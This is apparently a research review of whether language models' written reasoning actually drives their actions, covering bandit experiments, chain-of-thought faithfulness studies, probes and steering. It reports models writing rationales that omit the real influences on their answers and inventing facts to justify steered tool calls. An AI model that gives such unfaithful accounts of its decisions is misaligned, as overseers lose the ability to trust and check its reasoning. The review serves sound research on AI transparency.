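Acting on a phone screen seems to be harder. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that look at a screenshot, write their reasoning and then tap or type. A second model inferred which action the reasoning implied, and the researchers compared both that action and the one the agent took with the correct action. The reasoning was right more often than the action in 14 of 18 combinations of model and test set. Even the largest agents tested, with 72 billion parameters, reasoned to the right action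 but took a wrong one in more than 10% of steps.

Some of these are probably failures to aim at the right spot on the screen, since an action counted as correct only if all its details matched, and untrained models had especially large gaps on unfamiliar screens. Aiming isn't a problem when a model presses a coloured button by naming it. The second model also saw the screen, so where the agent's reasoning was vague, it may sometimes have worked out the right action itself. That would overstate both the quality of the reasoning and the size of the gap.

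Except for the flips under pressure, these rates are all well below the 64% of correct rationales that Gemma 2 27B followed with a greedy press. If Gemma 2 contradicted its stated conclusions about as rarely as these models did, most of its greedy presses must have followed a wrong conclusion, as in the printed answer. One of Li and colleagues' results supports this. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning in the reply as Gemma 2 does, had a correct conclusion in only 19–22% of its first flips, compared with about half for the two models with a separate trace. This is still a guess based on other models and tasks. Checking it would require reading the last sentence before the action in a sample of Gemma 2's bandit answers.

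## Evidence that the rationale does not produce the choice

Most of the evidence for post-hoc rationales comes from question answering, and the main methods date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models can rely on a hidden cue that their explanations leave out, as Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) note in *Therefore I am. I Think*. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. They treated later sentences as post hoc if adding them no longer changed the answer. They also added mistakes to the reasoning to see whether the answer changed accordingly. They noted that writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer.

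### Causes that the text leaves out

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) planted cues in questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When a cue influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. More reinforcement learning may not eliminate the remaining omissions. According to a summary in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning raised faithfulness at first but never made it complete.

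In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 frontier models on ordinary prompts instead of using planted cues, which are artificial. They found that the models often favoured an answer because of the question's template, then wrote reasoning to justify it. For example, a model that tends to answer "yes" to one form of question might select facts that support a yes. The researchers argue that several lines of evidence point to rationalisation rather than to the models recalling different facts on different occasions, although they did not trace the mechanism inside the models.

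These studies measure whether the rationale mentions the hint, not how much the rationale influences the answer. A hint that the answer is C may lead the model to recall mainly facts that favour C in its rationale, and those facts may then produce the answer. Such a rationale has a large influence even though it omits the hint. We therefore can't infer anything from the 59% or the 7% about r, the rationale's contribution in the simplified sum d + r.

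### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

The timing of a choice is more direct evidence, because text written after a choice is final cannot have produced it. Boppana and colleagues tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in three ways at successive points in the models' reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activations. They also cut the reasoning off and forced an answer, and had a second model read the text so far and report any answer it indicated.

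On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final answer almost from the start, well before the reader could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of these, on the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

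On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions reduced the mismatch without removing it. On MMLU, smaller models also settled on an answer later, probably because they knew fewer of the answers outright.

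A greedy press may be more like an easy exam question than a hard one, since the model can pick a button that has already done well straight from the list of past rewards. That choice could plausibly form early. On a recall question, however, the reasoning usually ends up supporting the model's initial answer, so the early and late answers agree whether or not the text has any influence. Cases in which the text comes to favour a different answer are more informative. In one, DeepSeek-R1 at first grew more confident in an answer about Python that was correct for an older version of the language. At step 38 its reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. The probe cannot show whether the text caused the switch, but the model was not simply defending its first choice.

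Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often went on to question and recheck their answers, but this had almost no effect on the answers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, similarly found that a model's preferred move in a grid world typically settled about halfway through its reasoning.

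To test the two sides of the boundary separately, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's work on competition mathematics by one to five, then forced the model to answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged when the errors came before the boundary | Answer unchanged when the errors came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly influenced the answer, which is evidence against the idea that a rationale never matters. But the comparison exaggerates how much more this text mattered than the text after the boundary. When the researchers put errors after the boundary, the model could still read all the correct work before it, but when they put errors before the boundary, they also removed everything after it. The text after the boundary also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers changed 28%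 of the answers.

The choice of cases also limits what the study can show about post-hoc reasoning. Because Scalena and colleagues were studying how an answer forms when reasoning helps, they dropped the problems that a model answered correctly without reasoning, and those on which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than half. This excludes many of the cases in which the whole rationale might be post hoc.

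An early boundary supports the post-hoc explanation of the bandit result only if it comes before the UCB calculation, or at least before the part that gives the untried buttons an infinite value. Suppose that Gemma 2 27B works out the values in the first 70% of its answer, writes "the button with the highest UCB value is green", and only then settles on green. The remaining 30% is post hoc, but the calculation came before the choice and could have influenced it.

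Even a forced action that stays green throughout the rationale would not establish the post-hoc explanation, which requires the probability of blue to stay the same as the model works out that blue is best. If a correct rationale raises blue's chance from 10% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the forced action is red both before and after it, so a researcher who records only that action misses a large effect. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a step that shifts probability between answers without changing the most likely one.

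### Actions decoded before any reasoning

The timing argument would be stronger if the choice could be detected before the model had written a word. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this for a real action, calling a tool such as a search function. They trained probes to predict the decision from the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, at the last point before the reasoning began. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The best probes scored over 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and over 0.9 in the fourth. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. Their predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at its end more than 80% of the time.

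However, a decision can be predictable before the model has made it. In one test case, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available sets the volume. The right action follows from the request and the list of tools, so a probe may do well by detecting that no tool fits. That is a reason for the decision, and the model might still need to work from it to the decision itself. In the button room, we could predict most of Gemma 2 27B's later presses from the list of past rewards alone, but this would not show that its calculation had no effect on them.

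Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also intervened. They computed the average difference between the model's activations before tool calls and before other responses, then added this vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. A similar vector from an unrelated task changed none. The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool on one test set, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the changed cases. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call. In the "Baby Shark" case, the model decided to play the song by setting the volume to 100.

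This is good evidence that a model will write a justification for a choice that something else has pushed it towards, but weaker evidence that the justification had no influence. The researchers applied the push throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the push could have biased the reasoning, which then influenced the action. Their own comparison supports this. On the same test set, the strongest push towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered directly. If the reasoning had no influence on the action, we would expect these figures to be about the same.

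Other models seem to decide while they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a policy trained to reason about whether to intervene or abstain. Through most of the reasoning, probes of its activations predicted the decision little better than a text-only baseline, but they improved sharply at the end, reaching a score of 0.976. In a mode without reasoning, probes could already read the decision at the prompt, with a score of 0.997. Whether a model has decided before it starts writing may therefore depend on whether it is about to write out its reasoning.

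Another problem with probing the reasoning itself is that a probe may detect the option the model is about to write, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic problems with several named candidates and probed it just before it first named a wrong one. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. If a probe detects "green" in the middle of Gemma's calculation, it may only mean that the model is about to write green's average.

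This does not account for the early answers on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU, its activations revealed the final answer much more strongly than the next option it would mention. The task probably matters, because on the synthetic problems a probe could not find the answer at the prompt, yet Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% of them right after writing out its reasoning. But the researchers changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they cannot tell which change reversed the result.

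### Rationalisation and disconnection

All this evidence shows that models sometimes settle on an answer and then write text that supports it. In a knowing-doing gap, however, the text supports a different action from the one the model takes. We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of post hoc rationale, those that justify a choice already made and those that are disconnected from the choice. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It reserves the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that rationalise a predetermined answer, and it has a separate category for steps that look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

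Rationalisation and disconnection predict different UCB calculations. If Gemma 2 27B had already chosen green and was rationalising, we would expect its calculation to be skewed towards green, perhaps with an inflated average for green or the untried buttons left out. The printed answer did overstate green's average, but this could just as well be an arithmetic slip. Across the whole experiment, most of the calculations before a greedy press still ranked an untried button first, so they were not skewed towards the model's choice. If the calculations had no influence on the choice, the likelier reason is disconnection, in which the model does the calculation because it was prompted to and chooses by other means.

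One answer can contain both disconnected reasoning and rationalisation. In the printed example, the calculation may be disconnected from the choice, while the concluding sentence and the explanation after the action may rationalise it.

Most faithfulness studies are not designed to detect a disconnection between the rationale and the choice. Tests with planted cues look for text that agrees with the biased answer and conceals the bias. Timing studies record when the answer stops changing, regardless of what the text argues at that point. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it examined both when the answer settled and whether the reasoning supported it.

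They cut each response off at eleven evenly spaced points and sampled several forced answers at each. They classed a response as prematurely confident if the share of these answers that matched the final answer did not rise steadily. A monitor model then counted the logical flaws in the full reasoning. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models. One was an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which makes it more like Gemma 2 than most models in this literature are.

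| Question set | Flaws per response, premature confidence | Flaws per response, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on the first set and small on the second and fourth. The most common flaw was a "wrong conclusion", in which the final answer contradicts the one the model's own reasoning supports. This is close to a knowing-doing gap. On CSQA, this flaw occurred 0.23 times per response with premature confidence and 0.09 times with gradual confidence. Gai and colleagues suggest that if a model has fixed its answer in advance, its reasoning cannot change the answer even when the two conflict.

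Their main example of this flaw is doubtful. The question asks which ideas James might not like. The model writes that James would likely favour option D, the "control model", and then answers A, "manual". At every cut-off point, at least 92% of the forced answers were also A. Gai and colleagues read this as a contradiction, but the question is about what James dislikes, so his favouring D is a reason not to choose it. At least in the words they quote, the reasoning fits the answer. If the monitor made the same mistake elsewhere, its count of wrong conclusions is too high. A second monitor checked the CSQA responses and agreed with the first on whether a response contained any flaw in 83.8% of cases, which leaves room for errors of this kind.

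A smaller experiment in the same study shows more clearly how written reasoning can be disconnected from a model's choices. Gai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. At some stages of training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the final equation. When told to write out its reasoning, one such version solved 59 of 100 puzzles and made 169 reasoning errors. A version that had kept writing its reasoning throughout training solved 98 and made 2 errors. The researchers conclude that the reasoning written on request no longer reflected how the model decided.

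Gemma 2 27B also wrote its UCB calculation on request, so its text may have been detached from its choice in the same way. But Gemma's calculations were mostly correct where it mattered, while the Countdown model's reasoning was full of errors, as we might expect of text that plays no part in solving the puzzle. The Countdown result is therefore not an example of a model failing to use correct text.

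Li and colleagues' study of answers that flip when a user objects provides examples of choices that do not follow from the rationale. When the model's answer first changed to a wrong one, its trace often still reached the correct option. They contrast this with cases where the trace switches to the wrong option along with the answer. When they removed the options from the general-knowledge questions and had Qwen3-32B answer in its own words, the trace was still right at 55% of first flips, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the effect. The figure was only 32% on grade-school mathematics, which they attribute to the last number in the chain already being the answer.

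These cases do not show that the text had no influence, because the user's repeated objections may outweigh it. Strict disconnection (r = 0) is a claim about what would have happened if the text had been different.

### Bandit choices with and without a rationale

The simplest test of influence is to remove the rationale and see whether the choices change. Unchanged answers are an unreliable sign of unfaithful reasoning, although researchers have often assumed that reasoning is more likely to be post hoc if a model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unchanged answers occurred mostly on questions where the model already held a strong belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common where its beliefs were weak. In the button room, however, removing the rationale did change the choices.

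Schmied and colleagues had the three Gemma 2 models play games of 50 presses on a set of ten buttons, with and without written reasoning. They recorded the share of buttons each model had tried by the end.

| Model | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | about 25% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 25% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | about 25% | 65% |

Models of every size tried two or three of the ten buttons on average without a rationale, while the two larger models tried six or seven with one. If the rationale had no influence on the action, removing it would not have made this difference. This is the most direct evidence against the post-hoc explanation so far, since it comes from the same task and model as the knowing-doing gap. The larger models were no better at exploring than the smallest one without a rationale, which suggests that they made better use of their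 reasoning.

The result has two limits as evidence about the gap. It concerns the short rationales that the models wrote under the ordinary prompt, but the gap appeared when Gemma 2 27B wrote out a full UCB calculation. Also, the extra exploration took place almost entirely in the first ten presses, while many of the greedy presses that make up the gap probably came later. The rationale may have influenced the first ten presses but not the other forty.

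The comparison also does not show that the argument in the rationale made the difference. A model that writes about its options may name several colours missing from the list of past presses, and naming them could by itself make the model more likely to press one. The extra text also gives the model more computation before it acts. Either effect would let the rationale influence the choice without the model acting on its conclusion. To isolate the effect of the argument, researchers would have to compare correct rationales with rationales of the same length that name the same colours but argue for a different button.

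When Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 2B without written reasoning, it barely matched what the untrained model achieved with reasoning. This makes sense if the rationale is the model's main source of exploration. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that a model tries, and a model that presses only two or three buttons rarely discovers that another gives a higher reward. Giving the 2B model more room to reason during training, with 512 tokens per answer instead of 256, raised its performance to that of the trained 9B model.

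The outcome was different when models learned to copy an expert. The researchers recorded 32,000 games (1.6 million decisions) by a player that followed the UCB rule, then fine-tuned models to imitate it, using data either with written reasoning or with actions alone. Both kinds of model came close to the expert's regret, so good choices in this task do not require written reasoning, at least after training. This is less surprising given that, for the first ten presses in a ten-button room, the UCB player only has to name a colour that is not yet on the list.

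In the simplified sum, training on actions alone must have changed the direct route, d, so that the history itself now favours an untried button. A correct press after a correct rationale therefore does not prove that the rationale produced it, because a model can learn to make the same press without writing anything. It remains unclear whether r was zero in Gemma 2 27B before this training, when the direct route still favoured the familiar button and the only visible argument for an untried one was in the text.

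## Evidence that correct reasoning fails to control the action

In an action-selection failure, the rationale has some influence on the action, but a competing influence is stronger. Gemma 2 explored much less when it had to answer without a rationale, which is evidence that the rationale has some influence. To find the competing influence, we need to know how the list of past rewards affects the choice when the model doesn't reason first.

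### The pull towards rewarded buttons

Schmied and colleagues give an example with ten buttons and a history of five presses. Blue was pressed three times and gave a reward of 1 each time, green was pressed once and gave 0, and red was pressed once and gave 2. They plot the probability that each size of Gemma 2 assigns to each button, and conclude that all three sizes put too much probability on actions that have already brought rewards.

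One history is weak evidence, but a larger test of the same model family examined whether a model favours a familiar button because its name appears often in the list or because it has given high rewards. The researchers took histories of 2 to 10 random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every button. They counted a choice as "frequent" only if the model preferred the most repeated button to one that had given better rewards. Gemma 2 2B made such choices 96% of the time, and Gemma 2 27B only 14%. The 27B model mostly behaved greedily, and it became less certain of its choice as the number of repetitions increased. Gemma 2 27B, the model with the measured knowing-doing gap, is therefore not just copying the most common colour in its prompt.

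The researchers appear to have measured these probabilities right after the history, without a rationale in between, since they ran the model once for each possible button and read off the result. If so, the probabilities reflect only the direct route, which is d in the simplified sum s = d + r. For Gemma 2 27B, d would then usually be negative when one button has given high rewards and the other is untried.

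The sum could also explain why exploration stops. At the start of a game the list contains few rewards, so d is close to zero, and even a modest r can send the model to a new button. Each good reward makes d more negative, while the argument for trying an untried button stays the same. Eventually the sum becomes negative, and the model keeps pressing its favourite button, which adds more good rewards to the list. This fits the behaviour of Gemma 2 27B, which tried new buttons for about ten presses and then almost stopped. However, Schmied and colleagues did not measure d and r at successive steps, and a full UCB calculation may have a different effect from the short rationales in their exploration tests.

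### After a forced first round

Schmied and colleagues also compared several ways of making the models explore. In the simplest, called try-all, the software presses every button once before the model starts choosing. This lowered regret for every model size and helped more than any other method they tried. They conclude that the models can choose well once they have information about every button, but struggle to collect it themselves.

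The failure seems to be in choosing a button that has no rewards listed beside its name. A model that could not turn values into a button press would also play badly after the forced round.

Two of the other methods help rule out simpler causes. One gave the model a summary of each button's count and average reward; computing these is most of the work in a UCB calculation. The other showed the model its own answer and asked it to correct itself. Neither helped as much as try-all, so missing arithmetic and careless slips are probably not the main problem, at least with the ordinary prompt.

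A player can benefit from try-all's forced round without reasoning at all, so try-all does not show that the models act on their reasoning once they have enough information. One such player presses some of ten buttons once each and then keeps pressing the one that gave the highest reward. In the medium-noise games, the buttons' true averages come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise in each reward also has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives this player's expected regret over 50 presses.

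| Buttons tried | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 (as many as Gemma 2 2B tried) | about 43 |
| 6 or 7 of 10 (as many as Gemma 2 27B tried) | about 37 |
| All 10 | about 33 |

The calculation covers only this crude player, not the models, but it shows that regret can be lower after try-all even if the rationale has no effect on the action. After the forced round, the button with the best record often also has the highest UCB value, so the direct route and the UCB calculation favour the same press, and both explanations predict good play.

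Average reward and UCB value would still conflict when a button has a lower average but a higher UCB value because the player has tried it less. If the models pressed such buttons after calculating correctly, that would be better evidence that they can act on UCB values even when average rewards favor another button. The published regret figures do not separate these cases.

### How early the choice forms

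Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied language models playing Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player combines elements to discover new ones. They looked for several quantities in the activations of the models' successive layers. The choice itself and uncertainty about the options appeared in earlier layers, while empowerment, which reflects how far an element opens up further discoveries, appeared later. They infer that the models settle on a choice too soon to take empowerment into account.

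This could plausibly keep a relevant consideration from affecting the action, but it doesn't fit the button room well. An untried button has a high UCB value because its reward is uncertain, and uncertainty is the quantity that appeared early. Most of the models in the game also relied mainly on uncertainty when exploring, though Gemma 2 neglected it.

The order of layers also differs from the order of words in the answer. A quantity that forms in a late layer while the model writes one word can still affect later words, because the model's input at each step includes the text it has already written. Gemma writes "infinite" before it names a button, so that word can affect which button it names.

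Rahn and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied how bandit choices form during generation, in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*. Their agents wrote thoughts before each action and tended to become overconfident on little evidence. The researchers found a direction in the activations associated with uncertainty about the action. Adding it while the model wrote made the agents explore more and express more uncertainty in their written thoughts.

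That result shows that an internal state can control exploration. It doesn't show whether the state affected the button press directly or through the written reasoning, since both changed together. To show an action-selection failure, a state would have to change the button press while the written reasoning stayed the same.

### Three ways of establishing what a model knows

Much of the other evidence for a gap between knowledge and action comes from studies that establish the knowledge differently from the bandit test. This difference determines what we can infer about a rationale from a mismatch.

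In the bandit test, the model writes the correct values in the same response as the action. It produces the action from text that includes those values, so they could have influenced its choice, and we can ask why they did not determine the action.

Other researchers test the model's knowledge in a separate conversation, as Paglieri and colleagues did with the dangers of NetHack. The model's earlier answer is then not in its context when it acts. If the action conflicts with that answer, the model may have failed to retrieve the knowledge, or it may have interpreted the task differently under the two prompts.

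Researchers can also use a probe to decode knowledge from a model's activations. That knowledge may never appear in the model's output, and the model may not use it at all.

Of the three kinds of knowledge, only knowledge written in the same response as the action directly raises the question of whether the model's reasoning was a post-hoc rationale or the model failed to act on it. The other two can reveal real failures, but they don't include the reasoning whose influence is in dispute.

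### Judgements about tools, asked for separately

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared 18 models' judgments about whether they needed external tools, such as a weather service, with their actual use of those tools. They gave each model a task and a list of tools and had it mark each tool as essential or not. They also gave it the task with the tools available and recorded which ones it called. Of the 1,076 tasks, 310 need external tools throughout, 398 need none, and 368 have some steps that need them and some that don't.

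Each task falls into one of four categories, according to whether the judgement and the act were right. The researchers call a right judgement with a right act "consistent competence", and a right judgement with a wrong act an "alignment issue". A wrong judgement with a right act is "behavioral competence", and a wrong judgement with a wrong act is a "cognitive issue". The directional gap is the percentage of tasks that are alignment issues minus the percentage that show behavioral competence. A positive gap means right judgements outnumber right acts.

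The table shows results for two variants of the same Qwen3 model, one that answers directly and one that thinks first. Figures are percentages of tasks, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Tasks and variant | Both right | Only judgement right | Only act right | Both wrong | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed, direct | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 | +42.58 |
| Tools needed, thinking | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 | +1.96 |
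| No tools needed, direct | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 | −37.18 |
| No tools needed, thinking | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 | +6.28 |

On tasks that need tools, the gap falls from +42.58 to +1.96 when the model thinks first. Li, Yue and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly turns already correct judgements into the matching tool calls. If they are right, this counts against the post-hoc explanation, because reasoning with no influence on the action could not have that effect.

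The rest of the table suggests a simpler reading, that the thinking variant was more likely to call tools whether or not a task needed them. It used the right tools in about 95% of the tasks that needed them, up from 55%, but it correctly used no tools in only 18% of the tasks that needed none, down from 45%. In the simplified sum, a general increase in tool calls would be a change in d, because it would not depend on what the model's reasoning concluded. The two variants also had different training, so the thinking text is not the only possible cause of the change in behaviour.

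The judgements are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they look. On the tasks that need tools, the models almost never marked an unnecessary tool as essential, and the researchers added irrelevant tools only in a separate experiment. A model that marked every tool as essential would therefore have scored about 100% on these tasks. The direct Qwen3 variant got 97% of them right but only 8% of the tasks that needed no tools. It may have marked nearly every tool as essential, in which case the +42.58 would largely reflect a model that marks tools as essential more readily than it uses them.

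The directional gap also hides mismatches, because those in opposite directions cancel out. It equals the share of right judgements minus the share of right acts, since cases where both are right add equally to each share. For the direct variant on tasks that need tools, this is 97.10 − 54.52 = 42.58. Researchers could compute it without knowing whether the judgement and the act agreed on any particular task. On the mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of zero even though 4.89% of tasks were mismatched in each direction.

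GPT-5 is a better example of a gap, since it judged correctly in over 92% of tasks, both those that needed tools and those that didn't. Yet in 39% of the tasks that needed no tools, it correctly judged that it needed none and then called one anyway. On the mixed tasks, it chose the right set of tools 82% of the time when judging and 9% of the time when acting, a gap of +72.55 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a gap of +44.51 percentage points on the tasks that needed tools. Reasoning before acting evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow the judgement it gives when asked.

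Even GPT-5's mismatches are not clearly mistakes. Under the judging prompt, the model decides whether a tool is essential, while the acting prompt gives only the task and sets no penalty for calling a tool. A model can judge that it could translate a sentence unaided and still call a translation tool to be safe, without contradicting itself.

The benchmark results do not favour either explanation, because the researchers did not compare the reasoning written during the acting runs with the tools called. GPT-5 may have argued against a tool and then used it, or it may have argued for using it, in which case its action would have matched its reasoning.

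### Knowledge decoded from activations

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently large gap in medical triage. Qwen 2.5 7B was given 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. A probe of the model's activations ranked a hazard above a harmless case 98.2% of the time (a measure called AUROC), but the model's written replies caught only 45.1% of the hazards.

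The researchers subtract the 45.1% from the probe's AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the 45.1% is the share of hazards the replies caught. On accuracy, the probe was right in about 96% of all cases and the replies in about 70%.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how the researchers scored the replies. Their software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it could miss advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. When they refined the software, the share of hazards caught rose to 72.9%.

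The probe may also have detected something other than danger, such as writing style. Half of the cases were real messages from patients, and 12 of these were hazards. One doctor wrote the other half for the study, and 132 of those were hazards. A classifier that recognised only which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already reached 96% at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. This doesn't prove that the probe relied on writing style, but it is doubtful that its score of 98.2% measures medical understanding.

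Even if the model did represent the danger almost perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether its rationales are faithful. The probe reads activations from the input, before the model starts its reply, and the study never compares a rationale with the action that follows it. The same probe could score 98.2% on a model that writes "this is an emergency" and then recommends rest, and on a model that never mentions the danger. Only the first model has a correct rationale that failed to control its action.

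Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model use the information. At layer 23, they computed the average difference between its activations on hazards it caught and on hazards it missed, and added this vector during generation. At the highest strength, the vector corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it did no better than a random vector. Clamping the features most associated with hazards in a separate analysis changed no outputs.

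These weak effects could mean that the model holds knowledge it cannot act on, as the researchers suggest, or that the probe found information that has little influence on the reply. A high probe score cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an intervention can help, which is why Okcu and colleagues edited activations in their grid world.

### Values in the reasoning and in the reply

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) comes closer to the bandit test because it compares the reasoning and the reply within one response. The study used 4,941 requests for advice on personal and ethical dilemmas. In one condition, the model wrote four steps of reasoning before its reply. A judge model then identified which of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, appeared in the reasoning and which appeared in the reply.

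GPT-4o often raised values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It kept security and universalism more often. The researchers suggest that training models to give socially acceptable answers may filter out self-interested values at the last stage. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the training creates a competing pull much like the one towards familiar rewards.

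The measure records only whether a value appears, so it can count a value as suppressed even when the reply follows the reasoning. This happens, for example, if the reasoning considers the user's ambition and decides against it, and the reply then doesn't mention ambition.

For their main result, they separately asked each model which values the advice should encourage and compared its answer with the values in its reply. On a measure where random labels score about 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it replied directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B also did worse after reasoning, whereas Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better. Reasoning can evidently move a reply away from the values a model states when asked separately, which is a different failure from ignoring the reasoning. The small drop might even mean that the replies followed reasoning that had drifted from those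 values.

Rakshit and colleagues tested more directly whether reasoning influences the reply. They had other models revise GPT-4o's reasoning to fit its stated values, then generated a new reply from the revised reasoning. They also tried rewriting the reply itself.

| Repair | Score after one revision | Score after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning, then reply) | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Reasoning only | 0.431 | 0.444 |
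| Reply only (starting from a direct reply) | 0.539 | 0.577 |

Correcting the reasoning barely changed the score, which suggests that better reasoning had little effect on the values in the reply. We would expect this if r were zero, or positive but too small to outweigh something else.

However, the comparison favors repairing the reply over repairing the reasoning. The system checked each rewritten reply with the same kind of judge that gave the final score, and kept it only if the score did not fall. Revising the reasoning could affect the score only indirectly, through the new reply. The researchers do not show how closely the revised reasoning matched the stated values, so some repairs may have failed before the new reply began. In blind comparisons, people preferred the replies based on repaired reasoning 57–60% of the time, excluding ties, so the repairs may have had an effect that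 the score did not capture.

### What training changes

Schmied and colleagues write that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. They trained Gemma 2 on bandit games, rewarding responses that led to high payoffs and penalizing those that contained no valid action. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model's regret had fallen, and the share of buttons it tried in a ten-button game had risen by about 12 percentage points, despite a drop in exploration during the first 10,000 updates.

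They did not repeat the confusion matrix after training. It covers only the untrained 27B model, while the reported training results are for the 2B and 9B models, which had struggled to write out the UCB values. Since the gap consists mostly of leaving buttons untried, more exploration would probably narrow it in a model that could still calculate correctly. But this is an inference from behaviour, and the gap has not been measured in the trained models. Wang and colleagues did repeat a version of the test after their own training, but too few of the rationales were correct for the improvement to be strong evidence.

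The frequency test shows a more mixed effect of training on the 2B model. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the model copied less, with "frequent" choices falling from 70% to 35%. It also tried more alternatives, with choices that were neither frequent nor greedy rising from 8% to 35%. The greedy share must therefore have risen from 22% to 30%, meaning that the model also chose the best-paying button more often on these histories.

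Lower regret is an even less reliable sign of a narrower gap. *When Greedy Wins* (2026) examined bandit agents trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating expert play. They had less regret than untrained models and performed about as well as standard bandit algorithms. But much of the improvement came from exploiting good arms more greedily, and the trained agents were more likely to stop exploring too early. Some agents trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by exploiting more.

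An agent could earn more reward while acting on fewer of its own UCB calculations. Suppose it ranks the blue button first because blue is untried, but presses red, which happens to be the best button. That press has zero regret, but the confusion matrix would count it as a failure to act on a correct rationale. The reverse can also happen. In one comparison, the untrained 9B model had lower regret than the trained one, and Schmied and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may have lost more reward than it could recover in 50 presses.

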